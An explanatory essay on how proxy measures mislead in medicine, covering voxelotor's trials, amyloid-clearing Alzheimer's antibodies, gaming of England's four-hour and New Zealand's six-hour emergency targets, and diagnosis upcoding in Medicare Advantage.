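In HOPE Kids 2, both markers improved. More children had a haemoglobin response on voxelotor than on placebo, and blood flow slowed by about 8 centimetres a second more in the voxelotor group. Three children on placebo had strokes and none on voxelotor did, which is consistent with the slower blood flow. But the children on voxelotor had 1.10 crises a year, compared with 0.58 on placebo, and eight of them died, compared with two on placebo. Pfizer's *Plain Language Clinical Study Summary* (2025) reports that the study doctors didn't attribute any of the deaths to the drug. As in CAST, each death on its own could look like a result of the disease.

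The deaths alone are weak evidence. If the drug had no effect, ten deaths would still split at least as unevenly as eight to two about one time in nine. The difference in crises is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.0006), although 52% of the voxelotor group had already had a crisis in the year before the trial, compared with 41% of the placebo group. That gap grew from 11 percentage points to 21 during the trial, so the earlier imbalance may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

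The deaths in RESOLVE are easy to misread. Eleven patients who took voxelotor died and nobody died on placebo, but the placebo period lasted only 12 weeks. Almost everyone then took voxelotor, and ten of the eleven deaths happened in this later period or after the researchers paused the drug, when there was no placebo group for comparison. Voxelotor raised haemoglobin by nearly 2 g/dL, but ulcers healed in three patients in each group.

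Pfizer paused dosing in the two later trials in May 2024 and withdrew voxelotor worldwide that September. It cited the trials and two US registry studies, which follow patients in ordinary care. Three weeks later it told the European regulator that programming errors had affected the registry results. In the corrected figures, crises rose slightly in one registry after patients started the drug, from 1.33 to 1.54 a year, and fell in the other, from 4.78 to 3.15. Part of the evidence for the withdrawal was therefore wrong, but the randomised trial results still stood.

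### Explanations for the extra crises

Nobody knows why patients on voxelotor had more crises in the later trials but not in HOPE. The European Medicines Agency and the experts it consulted considered several explanations.

Infections can set off crises, and most patients in the later trials lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria is common. Voxelotor had weakened immune responses in rats and monkeys, so it might have made infections more likely or more severe. But malaria was only slightly more common among children on voxelotor (28%) than among children on placebo (24%). Crises were also more common on voxelotor among children who had no malaria during the trial (52%, compared with 32% on placebo). Malaria may therefore have contributed to the crises, but it can't account for the whole difference.

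The agency argued that poor access to care and endemic disease should have affected both groups equally, because researchers had assigned the children at random. This rules out location alone as the cause of the difference between the groups, but the drug could still be harmful mainly where infections are common and hospitals are far away, which would also fit the results of HOPE. The agency accepted that the drug might affect some patients more than others, but found no way to tell which patients could take it safely. HOPE also included some patients in Kenya, so the trials weren't split strictly between rich and poor countries.

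Another explanation is that haemoglobin that holds oxygen more tightly may release less of it to the tissues, which a blood test for haemoglobin would not detect. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin rises from 8 to 9 g/dL, but each gram now releases 11% less oxygen. The tissues then receive about as much oxygen as before. The agency considered this possibility but did not find that it had caused the crises. If the explanation is right, voxelotor raised the haemoglobin count but also made it a less reliable measure of oxygen delivery.

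One expert suggested that a rapid rise in haemoglobin might bring on crises in some patients, and noted that doctors who give transfusions for sickle-cell disease deliberately stop short of a normal count. Another replied that patients in the HOPE trial whose haemoglobin rose more did not have more crises.

In October 2025 the agency's medicines committee recommended suspending the European authorisation until the manufacturer could identify patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. The committee didn't dispute that voxelotor treats anaemia, the condition the authorisation covered. Haemoglobin is close to a direct measure of anaemia. It becomes a proxy when doctors use it to judge whether a patient will have fewer crises, less organ damage or a longer life, and the agency said haemoglobin was not an accepted surrogate for those outcomes.

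### Clinic records and the next drugs

Doctors in the United States had not seen the harm that appeared in the trials. In December 2025, the ASH Research Collaborative, a non-profit set up by the American Society of Hematology, presented an analysis of clinic records for 388 patients prescribed voxelotor at US sickle-cell centres. Their rates of crises and hospital visits did not change significantly after they started the drug. About 2% of them died, compared with 4% of patients on other treatments, a difference that could be due to chance.

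These patients were older than the children in HOPE Kids 2 and lived in a country without endemic malaria, so the records are some evidence that the harm depends on who takes the drug and where. But their haemoglobin rose by an average of only 0.15 g/dL, and only 11% gained 1 g/dL or more, perhaps because many took the drug irregularly or at low doses. Such small rises provide little evidence about the safety of raising haemoglobin by 1 or 2 g/dL. The analysis also had no randomised comparison group and was not designed to detect rare events.

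The question is still open. CheckRare's *Oxbryta voxelotor clinical study analysis strives to get sickle cell disease treatment back on market* reports that the FDA has received the final trial, registry and safety data as part of an effort to bring the drug back.

Etavopivat, another sickle-cell drug, produced almost the same haemoglobin result as voxelotor. Hillenbrand (2026), in *Etavopivat Submitted to FDA After 27% VOC Reduction*, reports that 48.7% of patients on etavopivat had a haemoglobin response, compared with 7.2% on placebo. Patients on etavopivat also had 27% fewer crises. This reduction makes the case for etavopivat stronger, since the haemoglobin figures barely distinguish the two drugs. The FDA is also considering a related drug, mitapivat, for accelerated approval in sickle-cell disease. According to Brooks (2026), in *Mitapivat PDUFA Date for Sickle Cell Disease Extended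 to February 2027*, the FDA has delayed its decision by three months while it reviews new safety data.

Counting crises, which matter to patients, does not guarantee a reliable result either. *What's wrong with drug development for sickle cell disease?* (Brousse, Rees and Colombatti, 2025) discusses voxelotor alongside crizanlizumab, which reduced crises in an early trial but showed no meaningful benefit in a larger one. European regulators then withdrew crizanlizumab.

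### Clearing amyloid from the brain

In people with Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid beta forms clumps in the brain, known as plaques, before symptoms begin. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, and companies have spent decades developing antibodies that remove it. Brain scans can show within months whether an antibody clears plaques, but it takes much longer to learn whether it slows dementia.

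Biogen tested one of these antibodies, aducanumab, in two large trials with the same design. It stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. A later analysis with more data showed slightly slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other, although the drug had cleared plaques in both. The FDA's advisers voted against traditional approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead, because it judged that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help.

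Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Critics objected that accelerated approval is for drugs whose clinical effect cannot yet be measured, whereas researchers had already measured aducanumab's effect and found little. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided to pay for amyloid antibodies only if doctors collected further evidence on the patients who took them. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, before its confirmatory trial produced a result.

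Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, had better results. The main trials all used the CDR-SB, a scale from 0 to 18 on which a trained interviewer rates a patient's memory, judgment and everyday functioning. Higher scores are worse. The table shows how much the average patient worsened over about 18 months.

| Drug and trial | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, high dose (EMERGE) | 1.35 | 1.74 | 0.39 |
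| Aducanumab, high dose (ENGAGE) | 1.59 | 1.56 | −0.03 |
| Lecanemab (CLARITY AD) | 1.21 | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 1.72 | 2.42 | 0.70 |

The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed plaques, and traditional approval six months later after reviewing the results in the table. Donanemab went straight to traditional approval in 2024. For both traditional approvals, the FDA had evidence from patients' symptoms as well as their scans.

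Both drugs' average effects are smaller than the smallest change that matters by one widely used estimate, which is about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment and 1.6 points for people with mild dementia. That estimate is based on when doctors judged that a patient had meaningfully declined. The interviewer rates most items in half-point steps, so lecanemab's average effect is slightly less than one step on one of the scale's six items.

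### The Cochrane review and its critics

In April 2026 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published a review of 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. According to Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, the drugs remove amyloid, but their effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity were absent or trivial, well below established thresholds. The drugs also probably increase the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Most patients with these changes had no obvious symptoms, but the trials reported symptoms inconsistently and the long-term effects are unclear. The reviewers recommended that researchers look for other ways to treat Alzheimer's.

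Only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab, the two drugs that doctors can currently prescribe, so averaging them with drugs that failed could hide a real effect. If all 17 trials were the same size, and 15 had found no effect while the other two had found the differences in the table, the average would be about 0.07 points, which would be wrong for both the failed drugs and the successful ones. The older antibodies also differed in what they did to amyloid. Solanezumab, for example, bound dissolved amyloid and left the plaques largely in place, so its failure is weak evidence on whether clearing plaques helps.

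Cochrane's announcement doesn't answer this objection directly, but it suggests how the reviewers would reply. The review's senior author, the neurologist Edo Richard, says that removing amyloid does not correlate with clinical benefit. If he is right, it makes sense to treat the trials as tests of a single idea, and two modest successes among many failures support that idea only weakly. This seems a fair reason to doubt the theory, but a patient deciding whether to take donanemab needs to know what donanemab does, and the donanemab trial is a better guide to that than the average across all the trials.

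Each of the two approved drugs falls short of the thresholds by itself, so the reviewers' conclusion about the size of the benefit doesn't depend on averaging. The drugs' defenders argue more convincingly here that the trials were too short for almost any treatment to pass. The thresholds describe a decline that a doctor would notice in one patient, but the trials compared group averages over only 18 months. In the lecanemab trial, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points, so a drug that stopped the disease completely would only just have reached the threshold for mild dementia, and one that prevented half of the decline would have missed even the threshold for mild cognitive impairment.

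If decline is roughly steady, either drug delayed it by about five months over 18 months, compared with placebo. Some families would value that delay a great deal, while others would not think it worth regular infusions, repeated brain scans and the risk of bleeding. With continued treatment, the delay could grow or stay at about five months, but an 18-month trial can't settle which.

Aducanumab cleared plaques in two trials, but patients declined more slowly in only one. A scan clear of plaques shows that an antibody has reached its target in the brain, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the patient's decline has been delayed by five months or not at all.

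## The four-hour wait in English emergency departments

Waiting times are much more open to cheating than haemoglobin counts or brain scans, because a hospital's own staff record the times and the government uses them to judge the hospital's managers.

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer almost every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. For a patient who walks in, the clock starts at the reception desk and keeps running during examination and treatment. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) quotes a nurse who remembered that, before the target, patients lay on trolleys for 12 hours and some were still there when the nurse came back the next morning.

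The government wanted timely, safe care, and the share of patients who leave the department within four hours is a rough proxy for it. A patient who sees a doctor after ten minutes but goes home after five hours counts as a failure, while one who waits unseen for three hours and fifty minutes and then goes to a ward counts as a success.

The government first set the target at 98% of patients and lowered it to 95% in November 2010. Managers had strong reasons to meet it. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the government began publishing a yearly star rating in 2001 for each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs, while well-rated trusts could earn more independence. Trusts that met the four-hour target early also received money to invest. Later, in 2011–12, a hospital that missed 95%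 in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, but earned only $140 from an average visit.

Under the rule, a stay of four hours and one minute counts the same as a stay of fourteen hours. The King's Fund, a health think tank, points out that staff don't give up on patients after four hours, but that the headline figures don't show how long those patients wait.

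### How hospitals beat the clock

Reported waits improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients left within four hours, but in a national survey only 77% said they had. People misjudge how long they have waited, so falsified records needn't explain the whole gap. But Bevan and Hood found that nobody had systematically audited the official figures.

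Departures also bunched just before the limit. The National Audit Office's *Emergency admissions to hospital* (2013) reports that 24% of admissions from A&E in 2012–13 came in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Gruber and colleagues found a large spike at the same point among all departures, but none in records from a major American hospital. The spike shows that staff were responding to the limit. They may have been treating people faster, admitting people who didn't need a bed, or writing down the wrong time.

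Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that economists had already documented in Soviet factories:

- **Ratchet effects** arise when planners base next year's target on this year's results. A manager who could do much better holds back, to avoid a harder target.
- **Threshold effects** arise because a pass mark gives no credit for exceeding it. A department that usually finishes in three hours can let its patients wait for nearly four.
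- **Output distortions** arise when managers hit the number at the expense of something that nobody counts. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In A&E they found mostly output distortions. Some hospitals delayed the start of the clock by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* (Smith and Busse, 2010) lists the same practice among the predictable side effects of targets. (Smith is the economist who described measure fixation in 1995.) A separate rule required patients to reach a hospital bed within 12 hours of the decision to admit them, and some hospitals met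 it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

Staff could also stop the clock early by recording that a patient had left while the patient was still in the department, or by moving the patient to a short-stay unit, where the clock no longer applied. Moving patients is harder to judge, because a patient who needs overnight observation may be better off in a quiet unit than in a busy A&E, but one who is only waiting for a surgeon still has to wait after the move.

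Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring waits. The extra staff shortened waits in those weeks, but the resulting figures were a poor guide to waits during the rest of the year. Cancelling operations made other patients wait instead.

Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations gamed their targets, from 7% to 33% in the studies they cite. But the 33% comes from ambulance services and the 7% from waiting lists for planned care, so neither figure measures how many A&E departments gamed theirs. Bevan and Hood sort providers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither publicise their failures nor manipulate the data; "reactive gamers", who share the government's aims but cheat when they have the motive and the opportunity; and "rational maniacs",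 who reject those aims and hide what they do. They warn that saints and honest triers may learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage, and become reactive gamers.

The worst known example is Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. In 2009 the Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospitals, found that doctors there had left seriously ill patients in order to treat people with minor problems who had waited almost four hours. A nurse later told a public inquiry that senior colleagues had expected staff to falsify waiting times. The barrister Robert Francis, who led two inquiries into the trust, concluded in 2013 that its leaders had put national access targets, balanced books and a bid for greater independence ahead of acceptable care. The trust had also cut staff to save money, so it is hard to say how much of the harm would have happened without the target.

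### Looking for side effects

Although scandals like this are good evidence that a target can do harm, they are poor evidence of its usual effects. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) examined data from all 155 English hospital trusts for signs of gaming and effort substitution, which means neglecting unmeasured work in favour of measured work. Waits fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had predicted.

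The same two researchers had already studied the government's temporary incentives in *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007). Performance improved before and during the incentive periods, and it stayed better afterwards. If a hospital had merely brought in extra doctors for the measured weeks, its performance should have slipped back. The researchers explain the pattern as investment, because a hospital that prepares for an incentive by training staff or reorganising its work keeps the benefit when the incentive ends.

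These results don't contradict the cases Bevan and Hood collected. Twenty-five people losing their sight at one hospital would barely change an average across 155 trusts, and researchers can test for neglect only where records exist. But if gaming had produced most of the improvement, Kelman and Friedman should have found some evidence of it.

### Deaths on either side of four hours

Neither side had established whether the target was good for patients' health. Researchers couldn't compare hospitals with and without the target because every English hospital got it, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits beforehand. Gruber and colleagues instead used the four-hour limit itself to study the target's effect, with records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records.

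They first estimated how long patients would have waited without the four-hour limit. They counted departures in ten-minute intervals, excluded those between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. Within the excluded range, more patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and fewer left after. The surplus matched the shortfall, so they treated the extra early departures as patients who would have left after four hours without the target. These patients left an average of 59 minutes sooner, and the average reduction for everyone in the excluded range was 21 minutes.

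The next step was to compare deaths, and here a simple comparison would mislead. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so hurrying some of them out before four hours raises the death rate in that group even if the target harms nobody. Some invented numbers show how the study corrected for this:

| | Patients | Deaths expected without the target |
|---|---|---|
| Would have left between three and four hours anyway | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |
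| Would have left after four hours, but hurried through | 1,000 | 60 (6%) |
| Everyone who left between three and four hours | 3,000 | 100 (3.3%) |

If 86 of the 3,000 die, the death rate is 2.9%. This is 14% lower than the 3.3% expected for this mixture of patients, even though it is higher than the 2% for patients who would have left by then anyway.

Deaths within 30 days also fell by an estimated 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points. By one year, the estimated reduction had shrunk to 3%. The published version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 21-minute and 14% estimates.

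The target also distorted medical decisions. It raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about an eighth. The extra admissions, which Gruber and colleagues call placeholders, brought no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. They raised the government's costs by about 5%, which works out to $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasts only a year. That is slightly above the range that Britain usually accepts.

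Two patterns suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the placeholder admissions, saved lives. Patients with the most dangerous diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions than other patients. When the wards were full, doctors made fewer additional admissions, but mortality fell by about the same amount as on other days. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers caution that these comparisons between groups are not causal.

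The main estimate depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the target did not affect patients who stayed less than three hours. If doctors neglected these patients to treat someone who had been there for three hours and fifty minutes, the study would miss the harm. Gruber and colleagues found that when many patients were close to the limit, new arrivals likely to need three to four hours waited longer, but they found no such effect on patients likely to leave sooner.

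The other assumption is that the hurried patients were like those who stayed past four hours. They were similar in age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance, and they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too cautious. Doctors also had little choice about whom to hurry, since a typical department had only three or four patients near the limit at any time. But the characteristics the researchers could check explained only about 6% of the variation in deaths.

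Inaccurate records are perhaps a bigger worry. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of recorded times for suspicious rounding and judged that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. This check can't catch a nurse who signs a patient out at 3:52 while the patient is still in the department, because 3:52 isn't a round number. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine supports the target, but in a statement printed by CHKS, a health-data company, it cited the apparent death rates at 239 and 241 minutes as a sign of inaccurate data. If staff adjusted the times of patients who were doing well and left those of dying patients alone, mortality before four hours would look lower even though no lives had been saved. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is the explanation the study's tests are least able to exclude.

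Other evidence suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of more than five million English patients, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. Sicker patients may wait longer for reasons the records don't capture, so this is weaker evidence that waiting causes deaths than a randomised trial would be.

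### Six hours in New Zealand

In 2009 New Zealand introduced a gentler version of the target, which required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. The government published the results and the health minister informally pressed chief executives to improve, without England's elaborate rewards and penalties. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) followed four hospitals until 2012 and found gaming in all of them.

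One of their signs was rounding. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% should have had exactly 360, and a much higher share suggests that somebody adjusted times to fit the limit. They also measured the spike in admissions during the last 15 minutes by taking the share of admitted patients who left in that interval and subtracting the average share for the intervals on either side. If 9% left in that interval, 4% in the one before and 2% in the one after, the spike is 9 − (4 + 2) / 2 = 6 percentage points.

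| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Rounding to six hours, 2009–10 | Rounding to six hours, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | High | Very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Low | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Low | Very high |

The two hospitals that started with the longest waits gamed little until 2011, although the researchers had expected the worst performers to game most. That year, both opened new emergency departments with short-stay units, where they could put patients who were about to reach six hours.

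Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the target most, for nearly opposite reasons. At hospital 1, a new chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff who had few spare beds, so they moved patients into ward corridors or signed them out early. Hospital 4 had plenty of room, and its managers had made the target a priority for the whole organisation. It sent patients referred by family doctors straight to the short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency visits, and by 2012 it recorded 24% of its emergency patients as leaving within 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues say this made the target significantly easier to meet. The effect seems smaller than that, because if the 24% also held in the last quarter of 2012, leaving those patients out would lower the hospital's result only from 97.8% to 97.1%.

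At hospital 3, which never met the target, managers applied less pressure and some clinicians refused to falsify times. Their refusal fits Bevan and Hood's description of "honest triers". But overall, Tenbensel and colleagues found that senior managers' actions mattered more than the morals of bedside staff.

They also found that the real improvements came in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, describe the same sequence in English A&E waits and ambulance response times, which genuinely improved at first before gaming exaggerated the gains. One plausible reason is that the easy changes run out. A hospital can reorganise its triage only once, and moving patients down the corridor may then be the easiest way to gain another percentage point.

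### Attempts to replace the target

In April 2011 the British government tried to replace the four-hour target with eight clinical indicators. These covered time to first assessment, time to treatment, total time in the department, the share of patients who left without being seen, the share who came back within a week, patients' experience, whether a senior doctor reviewed high-risk cases, and whether the hospital avoided unnecessary admissions for certain conditions. The indicators addressed some weaknesses of the target. A hospital that left patients unseen for three hours and fifty minutes would do badly on time to treatment, and one that sent people home too early would see more of them return.

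But the four-hour target was still the one that cost hospitals money. The fines of $300 a patient date from 2011–12, the first year of the new indicators, and Gruber and colleagues found their spike in data from that year and the next. Managers had more measures to monitor, but little reason to stop focusing on the four-hour limit.

NHS England, which runs the health service, began another review in 2018. The Institute for Fiscal Studies lists the likely replacements as the time to a first assessment, the time to emergency treatment for the sickest patients, the average wait, and the use of same-day care to avoid overnight stays. An average has no threshold at four hours, so every additional minute counts. But short waits can hide a very long one. If eleven patients wait two hours each and a twelfth waits twelve hours, the average is still under three hours. Black (2022) opposed abolishing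 the target, because waits much longer than four hours raise mortality among admitted patients.

The four-hour target is still in use. *Reaffirming the NHS 4-Hour A&E Target*, by the consultancy The PSC, welcomed its return as the main measure after about five years of uncertainty. Hospitals are far below 95%, which England as a whole last reached in July 2015, so NHS England has set lower interim goals. The goal for March 2025 was 78%, and hospitals reached about 75%. In October 2025, NHS England set a goal of 82% by March 2027.

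With so many patients now staying past four hours, the way the longest waits are counted matters more. The traditional "trolley wait" starts only when a doctor decides to admit the patient. Someone who waits nine hours for that decision and five more for a bed spends 14 hours in A&E but has a trolley wait of only five hours. Since 2023, NHS England has also published monthly figures for patients who spend more than 12 hours in A&E, counted from arrival. The Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, accepts that total time may matter more, but warns that trolley waits could gradually rise if the NHS stops monitoring them.

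## Diagnosis codes and payment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers report the diagnoses that determine how much the US government pays them, much as English hospitals recorded the waiting times that their own government judged them by.

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. By 2025, 34.9 million people, or 55% of those eligible, had chosen a private plan, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

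If insurers received the same amount for every member, they could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. NBER's *Upcoding* explains that governments introduced higher payments for sicker members to discourage this. But the government can't observe how sick 35 million people are, so it uses their recorded diagnosis codes as a proxy.

Each member has a risk score, which is their expected cost divided by that of the average person in traditional Medicare, so a score of 1 is average. The score starts with age, sex and a few other characteristics. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, groups diagnoses into categories with similar treatment costs, and each category adds a published amount to the score. CMS uses one year's diagnoses to set the next year's payment.

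### What one code is worth

A 67-year-old woman's age and sex give her a score of 0.330 if she lives at home, has no disability and is not on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. A code for type 2 diabetes adds 0.166, according to a list of current values from Banner Health Network, a group of health-care providers.

CMS then makes two adjustments, set out for 2027 in its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). It divides the score by 1.079 to offset the upward drift of scores in traditional Medicare, then cuts the result by 5.9% because private insurers record more diagnoses. Suppose the insurer's base rate, the payment for a member with a score of 1, is $12,000 a year.

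| | Without the diabetes code | With the diabetes code |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Type 2 diabetes | – | 0.166 |
| Total | 0.330 | 0.496 |
| Divided by 1.079 | 0.306 | 0.460 |
| Reduced by 5.9% | 0.288 | 0.433 |
| Annual payment | $3,456 | $5,196 |

The code raises the payment by $1,740, or about half. Other codes raise it more. In an example from MedPAC, the payment for an 80-year-old man with diabetes in 2022 was $8,010, and a code for vascular disease added $3,620, bringing it to $11,630. The 20 most common categories add an average of about $3,400 a year.

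### More codes without more illness

Doctors in traditional Medicare are paid mostly for procedures, so they have little financial reason to record every diagnosis. CMS uses their incomplete records to calculate the payment for each diagnosis category, so a Medicare Advantage insurer can be overpaid even if all its codes are correct.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare have diabetes and cost $8,000 a year each, while the other 800 cost $5,000 each. Doctors have recorded only half of the diabetes cases. The 100 people with a diabetes code cost $8,000 on average, and the 900 without one cost $5,333 on average because 100 of them have uncoded diabetes. The code therefore appears to add $2,667 to a person's annual cost.

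An insurer now enrols 1,000 people in exactly the same health and records all 200 cases. It receives $5,333 for each member plus $2,667 for each of the 200, or $5.87 million in total. Their care costs $5.6 million, so the government overpays by about 5% even though every recorded diagnosis is accurate.

Insurers have several ways to find more diagnosis codes. One is the health risk assessment, a check-up that can take place at an annual wellness visit or a home visit arranged by the insurer. Another is the chart review, in which staff search medical records for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. MedPAC counted the payment categories that came from each source in 2022 and calculated how much insurers received in 2023 for the categories that had no other source.

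| | Health risk assessments | Chart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one category from this source | 7.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Categories recorded, across all members | 17.1 million | 33.2 million |
| Categories with no other source | 5.7 million | 9.0 million |
| Payments for categories with no other source | $15 billion | $24 billion |

Together, the two sources brought insurers about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to them. This is less than the sum of the figures in the table, presumably because some codes count under both headings. Home visits accounted for only about a fifth of the assessment money. The rest came from wellness visits and introductory check-ups.

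When a diagnosis appears only in an assessment, no doctor or hospital recorded treating it in the same calendar year. Some assessments rely on what members report, so they can record illnesses that ended years ago or that the member never had. But a lack of treatment that year doesn't prove a code is false, since a nurse may find heart failure in December and a doctor may start treating it in January.

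Chart reviews also have a legitimate use, because a doctor may treat a condition and forget to list it, or a claim form may not have room for every diagnosis. But several lawsuits allege that insurers searched for missing codes without checking whether the existing ones were correct. A search like that would inflate the total even if every code it added was accurate. If a set of records has 100 missing diagnoses and 100 wrong ones, the original count is right, and a reviewer who corrects only the omissions makes it 100 too high.

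Doctors often share in the proceeds. Some insurers send them forms listing diagnoses that a patient may have, and pay them for each form completed or each code submitted. Others own the doctors' practices, or pay doctors a percentage of the income they receive for those doctors' patients.

### Separating coding from health

Comparing average risk scores in private plans and traditional Medicare doesn't show how much of the difference comes from coding, because one may attract sicker people than the other. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) avoids this problem by looking at the average score for everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever type of coverage they have. Moving people from traditional Medicare to private plans doesn't make the county's population sicker, so if its average score rises as the private share grows, the likely reason is that private plans record more diagnoses.

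Suppose a county's residents would have an average score of 1 if all of them were in traditional Medicare, and that private plans record scores 10% higher. When the private share grows from 20% to 30%, the average score rises from 1.02 to 1.03. Researchers can calculate the 10% from that rise. Their estimate would be too high if health worsened in the counties where private plans grew fastest, but Geruso and Layton found that declining health did not explain the rise they observed.

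By one estimate, private plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports that the highest scores came from physician-owned plans. That fits the financial explanation, since doctors who own the insurer keep more of the money a code brings in.

MedPAC uses another method, which assumes that people of the same age and sex, with the same Medicaid status and living arrangements, are equally ill on average in both systems, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. It projects that scores in private plans will be about 10% too high in 2026, and still about 4% too high after the 5.9% cut, which will cost Medicare $22 billion. MedPAC also estimates that Medicare will pay $76 billion more in total than if the same people had traditional coverage,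 mostly because people who cost less than their risk scores predict tend to choose private plans.

Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is after the 5.9% cut, it is half of MedPAC's estimate or less. If it is before the cut, the disagreement is much larger, and the government is already taking back more than insurers gain from coding.

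Estimates from recent independent studies are closer to MedPAC's. One study found a difference of 17.4% in 2021. Another, which followed people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans, found 18.6% for the same year. Scores have since fallen because CMS changed the payment model, so these figures are not directly comparable with the projection for 2026.

MedPAC's projections are also uncertain. In March 2025, MedPAC projected a difference of 16% for that year, before the 5.9% cut, but a year later it had lowered the figure to 12%.

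### Neglected disease

The insurers' best defence is that they find real illness that traditional Medicare misses. An 80-year-old whose kidneys are failing may have no symptoms, and an insurer that sends a nurse to her home may be the first to notice. MedPAC accepts that doctors in traditional Medicare leave some diagnoses out and that more complete records explain part of the difference.

Laboratory tests can help check this defence, because an insurer's coding practices don't affect a blood result. MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who used such tests and medical records to compare the two populations. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. By contrast, Kronick and colleagues found obesity 96% more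 often in insurers' payment data than in traditional Medicare, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often.

These results suggest that private plans don't have more members with kidney disease, which supports MedPAC's assumption for that condition. They don't show that the extra codes are false, because insurers may be recording real cases that doctors in traditional Medicare miss.

The care that patients receive after a diagnosis is more informative. If an insurer has found neglected disease, its members should start to receive more prescriptions, tests or appointments. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues, who followed patients in private plans after their family doctors joined corporate practices. Risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but the patients didn't use more care. Scores that the researchers calculated from prescriptions didn't rise either.

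This is hard to reconcile with the discovery of a large amount of neglected disease, although some conditions need only monitoring, and good preventive care might replace other treatment. Researchers could get better evidence by independently testing patients whose only record of a disease comes from an assessment or a chart review, then tracking whether those who have it receive treatment and avoid hospitalization.

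Even if the insurers were right about every diagnosis, they could still be overpaid, as in the example of the 200 people with diabetes. Finding neglected disease benefits patients, but it doesn't justify paying insurers at prices that CMS calculated from incomplete records.

### Software that searches for codes

Nurses and medical assistants used to do chart reviews by reading records one by one. According to MedPAC, some insurers and their contractors now appear to use AI to select more accurately the charts most likely to increase revenue. This should produce more codes that increase payment for each chart that staff read. However, the $24 billion in the table covers all chart reviews, so it doesn't show how much AI has added.

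AI note-taking tools, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note, could also raise the number of codes. If a patient mentions an old kidney problem in passing, the draft may include it where a busy doctor would have left it out. But a rise in codes after a clinic adopts such a tool wouldn't prove that the tool inflates them, because a doctor who types less may have more time to examine the patient and find real conditions.

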